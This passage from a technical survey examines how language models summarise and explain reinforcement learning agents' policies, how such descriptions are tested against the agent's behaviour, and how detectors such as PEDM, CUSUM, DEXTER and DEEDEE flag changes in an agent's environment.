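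It then ranks the distances and chooses

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T_i}\left|\operatorname{rank}(d_i) - \frac{K}{2}\right|$$

The example below has five invented candidates and vectors of only two numbers, where real ones are far longer. The centroid is (0.4, 0.4).

| Candidate | Vector | Distance | Rank | Distance of rank from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Fetches the key, then opens the door | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.10 | 1 | 1.5 |
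| B: Fetches the key and opens the door, with an occasional wasted turn | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.22 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C: Heads for the nearest object, first the key and then the door | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 3 | 0.5 |
| D: Opens the door quickly in most episodes | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.32 | 4 | 1.5 |
| E: Wanders at random until it finds the key | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.45 | 5 | 2.5 |

B and C tie because, with an odd number of candidates, $K/2$ falls halfway between two ranks. Admoni and colleagues describe choosing the candidate at the median distance, which is C. Replacing $K/2$ with $(K+1)/2$ in the printed formula would give that result.

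The stated reason for choosing the middle-ranked candidate over A, the one nearest the centroid, is that summaries near the centre capture broad regularities and those further out capture detail, so the middle is a compromise. The experiments don't compare this rule with a simpler one, such as taking the first candidate, so its benefit is unknown. The pseudocode repeats the selection at every stage, so the log cut into five pieces would need 30 model outputs with $K = 5$. Because the rule compares candidates only with one another, a false claim that appears in most of them will probably appear in the selected summary too.

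### What the summaries look like

These lines come from the published summaries of the three Unlock agents:

| Agent | Line from its summary |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed, with a wide view | "consistently turns towards the nearest key or door, minimizing distance" |
| Short-sighted, with a three-by-three view | "follows a right-wall method, moving forward until encountering an obstacle before turning" |
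| Random | "frequently toggles doors multiple times or picks up and drops keys" |

The line about the right-hand wall is the most informative because it plausibly explains the short-sighted agent's 24 extra steps and a person can check it against the log.

Other lines are weaker. The short-sighted agent's summary also describes it as finding keys and doors "efficiently", which fits badly with an agent that takes twice as long as the other agent and fails in nearly a quarter of episodes. The summary adds that the agent's immediate field of vision heavily influences its decisions. The language model was asked about the field of vision, and its full summary of the agent with the wide view makes almost the same claim, so this line doesn't help readers tell the two agents apart.

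The Crafter summaries are longer and read more like an assessment of the agent. One describes an agent, trained with the reinforcement learning method DreamerV3, that reliably gathers wood, stone and water and makes basic tools, but struggles with advanced achievements and maintains its food and health less consistently than its drink. This is useful to a developer because it covers both what the agent does well and where it has difficulty. Experts and ordinary users judged SySLLM's summaries favourably overall, though such judgements are only one way to test whether a description is true.

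### Asking questions about a policy

A summary covers only the questions in its prompt. With Hayes and Shah's template system, people could already ask their own questions, and newer systems use a language model to interpret those questions.

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, store the log in a database. When someone asks "When will you turn right?", a language model translates the question into a database query, which in the key-and-door log would return the rows for $t = 3$ and $t = 4$. An ordinary program then writes the answer:

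1. It converts each measurement into a level such as "low" or "high", using thresholds that separate the agent's actions well.
2. It groups similar rows into clusters.
3. In each cluster it sorts the distinct combinations of levels by frequency and keeps the commonest until they cover a chosen share of the rows.
4. It keeps a feature only if all the remaining combinations agree on its level, joins these features with "and", and joins the clusters with "or".

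One test case was an agent that tilts mobile-phone antennas. Asked when the agent would tilt an antenna upwards, the system listed conditions such as low throughput with interference below medium, and gave the percentage of times each occurred. The prose is stiff, but each condition comes from a count over the log. Terra and colleagues had also tried three language models for the writing and found that the models "discarded a fraction of the information", but they give no figures.

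Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, let the language model do much more. Their system gives five roles to copies of a model, by default GPT-4.1. A coordinator chooses an analysis tool for the question, and an explainer puts the tool's output into words. A coder writes any program the analysis needs, an evaluator checks that the program matches the request, and a debugger suggests repairs. The tools cover three kinds of question:

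- Which measurements most influenced this action?
- What reward does the agent expect from it, when, and from which part of the reward function?
- What would have happened under a different action, a different style of behaviour or a different policy?

Questions about style are the least familiar. Suppose an operator asks what would happen if the agent behaved more conservatively. The system replaces the agent's actions $a_t$ with smoothed ones:

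$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

The language model sets $\alpha$ below 1 for "conservative" and above 1 for "aggressive". With $\alpha = 0.3$, if a pump is at 2 volts and the agent selects 4, the smoothed action is 2.6 volts. The system then simulates the consequences. For a question about a different policy, the coder first writes that policy as a program.

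Kim and colleagues tested the system on a simulated plant with four connected water tanks. The coordinator assigned 97.5% of 90 questions to the right type when its prompt included worked examples, and 96.6% when it didn't. These figures measure how often it chose the right tool, not whether the answers were correct, and Kim and colleagues judged the explanations only qualitatively. The system also needs the policy network and a simulator, so a stored log isn't enough. More importantly for policy descriptions, it explains only particular decisions, and Kim and colleagues leave questions about the policy as a whole to future work.

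*BXRL* (2026) argues that explanations should target recurring habits, such as circling the room before touching the key, which lie between a single decision and a whole policy. It represents each behaviour by a numerical measure, which in this example could be the number of circles per episode. The paper formulates the problem but leaves building and comparing methods to others. It acknowledges that whether explanations at this level help people is still an open question.

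### Where the method can break

The first weak point of SySLLM is the captioner. Suppose the room contained a red key and a blue key, and the agent always took the red one. If the captioner wrote only "key", no summary could report the preference, because the language model's input would contain no colours. Adding more episodes or candidates wouldn't help, since the same omission would affect them all. The MiniGrid action captions have a similar gap, because "move forward" records the command, and only the next observation can show whether the agent moved. This argument is based on how the method works, not on a measured error rate, though Admoni and colleagues name the reliance on purpose-built captioners as a limitation. For agents that receive camera images, they suggest vision-language models, which describe pictures in words. Such a model needs fewer hand-written rules, but it could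 omit objects or add ones that aren't there.

Rare acts can disappear at several stages. If an agent does something in 1% of its episodes, a log of 50 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no example, and a log of five has a 95% chance. When the log does contain one, the model may leave it out because it was prompted for recurring patterns. Summarising in stages can also lose it. Suppose the agent circles the room in one episode out of 50 and the program cuts the log into ten pieces. At most one of the ten summaries passed to the final round would mention the circling. If each round had a 50% chance of keeping the detail, it would survive both rounds 25% of the time. A summary can also overstate a rare act. "Sometimes circles the room" is true of the five episodes in one piece, but it becomes misleading if the final summary applies it to all 50.

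Admoni and colleagues state that summarising in stages preserves coverage across all episodes. The model does read every episode this way, but they didn't test whether the summaries keep what is unusual in them.

Terra and colleagues measured a related loss in their own system, where the program deliberately drops the rarest combinations in each cluster. The table gives average results for different shares of rows kept. The F1 score measures how well rules extracted from the answers reproduced the agent's actions.

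| Share of rows kept in each cluster | States matching no condition | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2% | 53.3 |
| 70% | 3.7% | 54.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 42.6 |

Keeping every row gave full coverage but the worst F1, because a few odd rows can remove a feature from a condition and make it vaguer. Terra and colleagues therefore chose to keep 70%. Like pruning a decision tree, this works better for typical behaviour than for unusual behaviour.

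The third problem is that the model may attribute a motive to the agent that the log doesn't support. This error has been measured in explanations of single actions. In ambiguous moments of the rescue task, GPT-4 mistook exploring agents for rescuing ones when it had only raw samples of their behaviour. Nobody has established how often this happens when a model summarises a whole log. With more episodes, the model might correct its assumption, or it might interpret them all to fit that assumption.

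The summary of the random Crafter agent suggests that the risk is real. This agent chooses every action at random, yet its summary describes a "poor survival strategy" and "a lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures". The log does contain failures, but the agent had no strategy. The summary also reports a high frequency of the "do nothing" action. An agent that samples uniformly chooses that action no more often than any other, so the claim is wrong unless the game or the recording replaced some of the agent's choices.

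Readers are unlikely to catch such additions. In their 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to mark anything false or illogical in explanations of the rescue agents. They found no significant relationship between the marks and the statements GPT-4 had invented. Some participants noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but preferred it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent.

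## Testing whether a description is true of the agent

Readers seldom notice invented claims, so a description needs a test that doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds. Researchers have used four such tests, but a false description can pass any of them.

| Test | A description passes if | A false description can pass because |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | people who have watched the agent make or accept the same claims | the experts can share its mistakes |
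| Recognition | a reader can use it to pick the agent out from others | one correct detail may be enough |
| Prediction | a reader can use it to say what the agent will do next | common actions are easy to guess |
| Rebuilding | a program written from it acts like the agent | errors in rare situations barely change the score |

### Agreement with experts

Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students with experience of training reinforcement learning agents to describe the agents that SySLLM had summarised. For each agent, three of the students watched a 120-second video and wrote a summary, following the same guidelines as the language model. The researchers split all the summaries into key points, each making a single claim about behaviour, and matched the points by hand. A full match scored 1, a partial match 0.5 and no match 0.

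Recall measures how much of the experts' summaries SySLLM's summary covers. With $K_S$ for the claims in SySLLM's summary, $K_j$ for those of expert $j$, and $m$ experts,

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|K_j|}\sum_{k \in K_j}\max_{k' \in K_S}\text{match}(k, k')$$

Precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts support. Each expert also judged whether the claims they had not made themselves were right.

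$$\text{Precision} = \frac{1}{|K_S|}\sum_{k \in K_S}\max_{j}\,\text{match}(k, K_j)$$

The maximum over $j$ means that a claim counts as supported if any one expert matches it, even if the other two reject it. In this invented example, the choice makes a large difference:

| Claim in the summary | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key before going to the door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
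| Follows the right-hand wall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Avoids going back over its path | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Checks each corner for keys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | | | | 0.63 | 0.38 |

However, the published figures for each agent don't seem to follow the printed formula. Most of them equal the average of the three experts' figures, which is the stricter calculation. For the agent in Dynamic Obstacles, a MiniGrid task with moving balls, the experts' figures were 0.692, 0.692 and 0.923. The reported precision is their average, 0.769, whereas the formula would give at least 0.923.

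Averaged over eight agents, recall was 0.840 and precision 0.839. Admoni and colleagues describe both as consistently above 0.8, but in their table three agents fall below 0.8 on recall and two on precision. The lowest precision was 0.769, for Dynamic Obstacles, and the lowest recall was 0.687, for the goal-directed Unlock agent. For the Unlock agent, SySLLM covered 50% of one expert's points and 92% of another's. People evidently notice different things in the same video, so recall depends partly on which expert's summary is used. Knowing how well one expert's summary covers another's would show roughly what recall to expect from a good summary.

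All the experts rejected one claim, that the agent in a task called Crossing frequently checks for walls. Agreement between the experts and the model is weaker evidence than it looks, because both had the same list of things to look for, which pushes their summaries towards the same topics. Experts also judged many claims only after reading them, and accepting a plausible claim is easier than thinking of it. The model read 50 episodes for each MiniGrid agent, so a two-minute video may not show whether its claims about rare behaviour are true.

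The summary of the random Crafter agent had the highest precision, 0.929, even though it criticised a strategy the agent didn't have. The experts accepted nearly all of the summary, presumably because a random agent looks like a bad player.

### Recognising the agent

In a second study, Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM's text with video highlights chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They recruited 200 people online and kept 192 after attention checks. Each participant watched a two-minute video of an Unlock agent, rated both kinds of summary, and said which better reflected the agent's policy. Most participants (75.5%) preferred the text, and the average strength of preference was 5.97 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral.

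The participants then saw a summary of an agent, as either text or highlights, and chose which of three 20-second videos showed the same agent. They did this once each for the goal-directed, random and short-sighted agents. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. However, people who had read text were significantly more confident in their answers for the short-sighted agent.

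People preferred text three to one, but it brought no detectable gain on the task. A study with roughly a hundred people per group could miss a modest difference, so this result doesn't prove that the two formats are equally informative. The preference shows that people find text clearer or more pleasant to use, which matters if they are going to read it at all, but it can't replace a test of whether the text is true.

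In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found the same gap with other kinds of explanation. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw a game position with an explanation of the agent's decision and picked the agent's goal from the four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

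| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

With the text about expected rewards, people were accurate mostly for the agent that tried to die, because only that agent expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance. People's ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. With the sentence about the next action, people were right less often the more confident they were.

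Participants who saw only that sentence chose "survive" or "eat dots" 255 times out of 400, although each goal was correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to stay alive than trying to die. GPT-4's descriptions of the search-and-rescue agents reflected a similar assumption when it was given no decision-tree path. If the writer and the reader of a description both expect sensible behaviour, the reader is unlikely to notice when the writer has wrongly assumed it.

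Recognition also depends heavily on which other agents are in the comparison. The sentence "It picks things up and drops them again" would identify the random Unlock agent among the three, even if every other sentence in its summary were false. A harder test would use two agents that differ in one habit, such as which of two keys they take first.

### Predicting what it does next

In most user tests in this field, people predict the agent's next action. Their answers are easy to check, but the score means little without a baseline. If an agent moves forward in 14 steps out of 20, a reader who always answers "move forward" is right 70% of the time without any description. The maximum score is also lower when the policy chooses randomly between actions. If the agent turns right 80% of the time in some position and left otherwise, even a perfect description can't raise accuracy there above 80%.

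As Gyevnar and Towers point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal, so predicting one of them reveals little about its overall strategy. They list some alternatives:

- Readers can predict the agent's overall goal, as in the Ms. Pacman study, but researchers must train a separate agent for every goal on the list.
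- They can predict its next sub-goal, such as crossing a bridge, but nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal.
- They can say what change to the situation would make the agent act differently. This tests understanding more directly, though finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation.

A correct prediction can also come from a wrong account of the agent's behaviour, as many of GPT-4's did for the rescue agents that moved in a fixed pattern. As with a surrogate's fidelity, an average score barely changes when the account omits something the agent rarely does.

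### Rebuilding the policy

The most demanding test is to write a program from the description and check whether it acts like the agent. The benchmark *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, June 2026) includes this test. Its hidden targets are 75 programs that play five games, including BattleSnake (a multiplayer version of Snake), poker and Halite, in which a player commands many map cells at once. Language models wrote these programs for an earlier competition, so the targets aren't reinforcement learning agents, but inferring a policy from behaviour is the same problem.

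The learner is a language model that can write and run code. It works as follows:

1. The target plays 20 opponents, and the learner receives the recorded games.
2. The learner compares its current program with the target's recorded actions and edits the program, with up to 30 steps for reading files, running scripts and making changes.
3. In the active version, it can also write up to five opponents of its own, designed to force the target into revealing situations.
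4. The process repeats for five rounds.

The score is the average distance between the rebuilt policy $\hat\pi$ and the target $\pi^*$ in new games played by the target:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(\hat\pi(s_t), \pi^*(s_t)\big)$$

In BattleSnake, $d$ is 0 if the two choose the same direction and 1 if they don't, so $D = 0.25$ means they disagree on a quarter of moves. In poker, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a much smaller error than folding. When given recorded games and allowed to design opponents, the twelve models tested closed 34% to 72% of the distance between a simple starting program and the target.

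In the description-only version, the learner sees written reports instead of the games. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, looks at situations where the learner's program and the target acted differently, and writes a report of the target's apparent rules. The learner also cannot design opponents, so the fair comparison is with learners that received raw traces but could not design opponents either. Lower figures are better.

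| Learner | BattleSnake, traces | BattleSnake, reports | Halite, traces | Halite, reports | Average, traces | Average, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

The averages cover all five games for the two GPT models but exclude poker for DeepSeek and Gemma, which produced no valid code from the reports in that game.

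Rahmani and colleagues conclude that raw traces are the best source of information and that descriptions generally lose fine detail. The BattleSnake results fit this conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini disagreed with the target on 21% of moves when given traces and 42% when given reports. Its average of 0.35 over the five games was no better than that of a baseline that takes the best of five programs drawn at random from the pool. But on Halite all four learners did better with reports, and DeepSeek also did better with them on average. Perhaps a summary helps when each turn contains commands for many cells and the raw record is hard to read. Some of this could also be noise, since repeated runs of Gemma on Halite barely agreed on which targets were hard.

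The result applies only to reports that concentrate on the learner's current errors. A policy description covers typical behaviour, so a summary like SySLLM's might score worse on this test. The score also depends on both the quality of the description and the learner's programming skill. A low distance is good evidence that the reports contained what the learner needed, but a high one could result from a poor description or poor programming.

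The score averages over the situations that the target actually reached, and Rahmani and colleagues note that rare situations may matter more than their share of the average. They also note that different programs can behave almost identically in a limited number of games, so a rebuilt program with a good score may still use different rules from the target.

### What the agent does and why

A description has behavioural fidelity if it matches what the agent does, and causal fidelity if it also identifies the computation that produced that behaviour.

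Suppose we describe the key-and-door agent as turning right because the door is to its right. This fits the log at $t = 4$, but so does a policy that turns right whenever the agent holds the key and the door isn't straight ahead. To tell them apart, we could put the door on the agent's left and see which way it turns. If the log already includes such a room, we can use it to rule out one of these policies, but others will fit the whole log just as well.

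The argument can be made general. For a policy without memory, the probability of a log is

$$\Pr(B \mid \pi) = C\prod_{\tau \in B}\,\prod_{t}\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

where $C$ depends only on the environment. Two policies that give the same probability to every recorded action therefore give the same probability to the whole log, and no analysis of that log can favour one over the other. They might act differently elsewhere. They might also act identically everywhere and reach their decisions by different computations. A log alone can therefore support only claims of behavioural fidelity.

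Readers also want to know why an agent acts as it does. One participant in the SySLLM study liked a summary because it explained why the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random. But the log the summary was based on wasn't enough to confirm that explanation.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, draw the same distinction for driving models that write out their reasoning before they act, calling the two kinds behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness. A recorded run can show whether the scene, the reasoning and the manoeuvre are consistent with one another. They must be consistent if the reasoning caused the manoeuvre, but the model might have chosen the manoeuvre in some other way and produced a matching justification. Editing the reasoning tests this directly. If the reasoning causes the manoeuvre, replacing "keep lane" with "turn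 right" should change the car's planned path to a right turn.

An annotator also compared 200 pairs of a driving model's responses from before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. This is a reason not to treat a language-model agent's account of itself as the cause of its actions, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect.

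### Scoring explanations against the network

With access to the policy network, researchers can at least estimate which inputs influenced an action. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, used such estimates to score explanations of single actions in CartPole and Lunar Lander. They gave each language model the state, the action and a list of how much each input had contributed, calculated by a method called Integrated Gradients. Human graders then gave two scores from 0 to 2:

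- Soundness is 2 if the explanation describes the action's effects correctly and connects them to the agent's goal, 1 if it is vague or incomplete, and 0 if it contains an error or contradicts the goal.
- Fidelity is 2 if the explanation covers all the most influential inputs and 1 if it covers some. It is 0 if the explanation covers none of them or if soundness is 0.

The study compared three ways of producing explanations. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons step by step and answers once. In tree search, it criticises and rewrites its explanation over four rounds, and an evaluator scores the versions and picks the best. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on 500 explanations per game that OpenAI's o1-preview wrote and people checked. Each cell gives soundness and then fidelity for Lunar Lander, averaged over 15 states and three runs.

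| Model | Chain of thought | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48, 0.48 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.90, 1.81 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.72, 0.72 | 1.22, 1.18 | 1.81, 1.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05, 1.02 | 1.84, 1.69 | 1.75, 1.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51, 1.51 | 1.90, 1.87 | – |
| o1-preview | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 | – |

Small models gained most from fine-tuning. Tree search worked well for GPT-4o and Claude but less well for the smaller models, apparently because they judged their own drafts poorly. LLaMA 8B's soundness rose from 1.00 to 2.00 when Belouadah and colleagues used a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, as its critic and evaluator. The two LLaMA models did worse with fine-tuning and tree search combined than with fine-tuning alone. On CartPole, which was easier, all three fine-tuned models scored a perfect 2.00. The test can no longer separate strong models, since o1-preview,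 a model from 2024, already had perfect scores on both games.

The fidelity score tests only a little more than behaviour. The models received the list of influential inputs in their prompts, so the score mostly measures whether they used the list correctly. The list is an estimate of influence and doesn't describe the steps of the network's computation. An unsound explanation automatically gets zero for fidelity, so the soundness and fidelity scores can't vary independently.

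Belouadah and colleagues also tried to replace the human graders with a majority vote of three language models. The vote caught 66% of the unsound explanations and passed about 18% of them as fully sound. It caught 80% of the unsound explanations in a larger set that included deliberately broken ones. Like human readers, the models tended to give full marks to fluent explanations that were only partly correct.

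The soundness rule has a more serious problem for anyone looking for misbehaviour. For example, it gives a zero to the explanation that the lander fires its engine to move away from the landing pad, because this contradicts the goal. If a faulty agent did fire its engine for that reason, the true explanation would score zero, and a false one with a sensible motive could score higher.

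## Detecting changes in the agent's surroundings

A policy description can be true when someone writes it and become false because the agent's surroundings change. For example, a sensor may fail or a floor may get wet, putting the agent in situations its log never covered. Detectors for environmental anomalies learn from a log of normal runs and give each step of a new run an anomaly score.

### Scoring a single step

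One simple score measures how far an observation lies from the average one. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how much each measurement usually varies and which measurements vary together:

$$z_t = (x_t - \mu)^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(x_t - \mu)$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation (some versions add the action and the next observation), $\mu$ is the average over the normal log, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the values vary together. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inverse stable. Suppose a lander's tilt and sideways speed both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 because the craft usually drifts in the direction it leans. Ignoring $\lambda$, a tilt of 1 with a speed of 1 scores 1.1. A tilt of 1 with a speed of −1 scores 10 because the combination is rare, even though each value is ordinary on its own.

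Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to features inside the policy network instead of to raw observations. They fitted a separate mean and covariance to the features for each action and scored a state by its distance to the nearest action's mean. They set the threshold so that, in theory, 5% of normal states would exceed it. They tested the method on six Atari games, with outliers making up half the states, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When they fed frames from the game Asterix to an agent trained on Breakout, the plain version was right 50.4% of the time. A robust version, which estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly grouped part of the data, was right 90.6% of the time.

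Some of that gap may come from the threshold, because the two versions probably had quite different false positive rates. In the test with altered frames from the game Enduro, the plain version was right 99.4% of the time, so it flagged at most 1.2% of normal frames. The robust version scored the same 95.9% on five of the six kinds of outlier in that game, as would a detector that caught every outlier and flagged about 8% of normal frames.

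A distance from past observations can't reveal a fault that leads to ordinary-looking states. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, instead checks whether the last action had its usual effect. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network outputs a probability distribution, and the program draws 200 guesses from each. The anomaly score is the squared error of the best guess:

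$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\big\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ is guess $k$ from network $m$. A step therefore counts as normal if even one of the 1,000 guesses is close to what happened. Haider and colleagues also tried the average, median and maximum error, and the minimum worked best.

Ensemble disagreement uses similar networks but ignores the outcome. It measures how far the $M$ predictions lie from their own average $\bar{s}_{t+1}$:

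$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m)} - \bar{s}_{t+1}\big\rVert^2$$

Networks trained on the same data should agree where the data contain many examples and diverge where they contain few. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door task is three cells from the door and moves forward on a floor that has become slippery. Three networks predict that the door will be 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 cells away, but the agent slides two cells and ends up one cell away. The smallest squared error is 0.81, while the variance of the predictions is only 0.007, because all three networks make nearly the same wrong prediction. In tests by Haider and colleagues on four tasks, scoring by this variance gave an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.74, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the prediction error. They suspect that the networks often made the same overconfident mistake.

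### Adding up weak evidence

A small fault may never produce one large score, but it can produce many slightly raised ones. The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, dates from 1954 and adds these up:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is any per-step measurement, such as a prediction error, and $\nu$ is its average in normal runs. The slack $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum grows only while the measurement stays above $\nu + k$, and it can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later fault. With a reference mean of 1 and a slack of 0.5:

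| Step | Residual $e_t$ | Residual minus 1.5 | Sum $g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm at step 5. If the fault began at step 3, the detection delay is two steps. A single residual of 3.0 followed by normal values of 1.0 would give sums of 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, which stay below the threshold and raise no alarm. CUSUM therefore suits lasting changes but tends to miss brief ones.

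### Three rounds of tests

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built an early set of benchmarks from seven standard control tasks. They recorded 10,000 normal runs per task and introduced faults at random moments in other runs. Half the fault types affected the sensors, for example by setting a reading to zero, and half affected the dynamics, for example by adding wind or changing gravity. They avoided faults that made the agent crash at once, since those are trivial to notice. Their detectors predicted future observations from past ones and passed the prediction errors to CUSUM.

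Averaged over four prediction models, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the task, but only 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. Alarms typically came five to seven steps after the fault, but they also went off on roughly 10% of normal steps. Random alarms at that rate would follow a fault within about ten steps on average, so the short delays are weak evidence that the models detected the faults quickly. Danesh and Fern wrote that false alarms needed to fall by orders of magnitude.

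Haider and colleagues concentrated on changes in dynamics, including heavier limbs, outside forces and distorted actions. With severe changes, PEDM reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96. Its advantage was clearest on CartPole, where no other detector exceeded 0.65. The agent kept the pole balanced despite the fault, so the states still looked normal and the fault was detectable only in the effects of the agent's actions. PEDM was close to chance with changes of about 1%, which Haider and colleagues accept because such changes hardly affected the agent's reward.

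Choosing PEDM's threshold was harder. Setting it to the highest score on held-out normal data worked reasonably well on three tasks, but on HalfCheetah this gave an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.83 using the average score. HalfCheetah episodes were at least five times as long as those in the other tasks, so the held-out data contained more outlying high scores, and the largest of these made the threshold too high.

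Nasvytis and colleagues then found a kind of fault that one-step prediction mostly misses. Dust on a camera lens causes the same error frame after frame, whereas most earlier tests had added fresh random noise at every step. They trained agents with uncorrelated noise and then, partway through a run, switched to noise that carries over from earlier steps:

$$Y_t = \phi\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

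PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59 when the sensor noise kept the same overall level and changed only in its pattern over time.

Their own detector, DEXTER, uses the last ten observations instead of one transition. It computes hundreds of statistics for each sensor reading separately, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. It passes these to an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random points. An unusual case ends up alone after few splits, so it gets a high score. DEXTER averages the scores over all readings. It had the best AUROC in 17 of 18 settings with correlated sensor noise. On CartPole, with CUSUM added to both detectors, DEXTER raised the alarm after 13 to 23 steps and PEDM after 79 to 199.

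PEDM was still far better at detecting severe changes in CartPole's dynamics. It had an AUROC of at least 0.90 and raised alarms within three steps, while DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.71 and took 50 steps or more to raise an alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

They also report that DEXTER did better than PEDM on minor changes, but this result is doubtful. On CartPole, DEXTER scored 0.72 to 0.76 on minor changes, which is higher than it scored on severe ones. A detector that responds to a fault should score higher on severe changes. None of the AUROCs in their tables is below 0.5, so they may have reported one minus the AUROC whenever that was larger. Haider and colleagues had found that an isolation forest scored 0.23 on minor changes to CartPole, because it gave higher anomaly scores to the first moments of a run, before the cart settles, than to the fault.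 Subtracting 0.23 from one gives 0.77, which is close to DEXTER's scores. DEXTER also uses isolation forests, so its apparent success may partly reflect the start of the run.

The alarm times may also be unreliable. Nasvytis and colleagues set the CUSUM threshold from normal runs, aiming for 1% of them to raise an alarm. But in the published pseudocode, the sum can fall below zero during this calibration and not during use. For example, if three scores differ from the average by −2, 1 and 1, the sum peaks at 0 in calibration but reaches 2 in use. If the program followed the pseudocode, the threshold was too low, and more than 1% of normal runs would have raised an alarm.

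### Two statistics instead of hundreds

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, published in October 2025, kept DEXTER's design but replaced its 794 statistics per reading with two. The first is the average over the window. The second measures how similar the latest value $x_w$ is to the earlier ones:

$$s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w - x_i)^2\right)$$

where $s$ and $\sigma$ are settings. The similarity is highest when all the values are equal and falls towards zero as the latest one moves away from the rest. The average responds to lasting shifts, and the similarity responds to changes in the signal's short-term shape. Training took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER.

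DEEDEE beat DEXTER in six of 12 settings with correlated sensor noise and tied in one. It won in ten of 12 settings where the noise affected the dynamics. This is good evidence that most of DEXTER's statistics were unnecessary. But PEDM did much better than DEEDEE on four of the five types of severe change to Reacher, a simulated robot arm, scoring 0.95 to 0.99 against 0.65 to 0.72.

In seven of ten comparisons on the older tests, DEEDEE's AUROC was identical for the minor and severe versions of the same change. If the severity of a change doesn't affect the score, the detector may be responding to something else, such as the time elapsed in the run. Aljaafari and colleagues don't settle what DEEDEE responds to, but they ask whether it mainly detects that noise has appeared, whatever its type.

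### What a detection guarantee is worth

None of these detectors has a guarantee on its error rate. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) set out to provide one in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They also broadened detection to include states that the agent rarely met in training, such as a lander moving unusually fast, even if nothing in the environment has changed.

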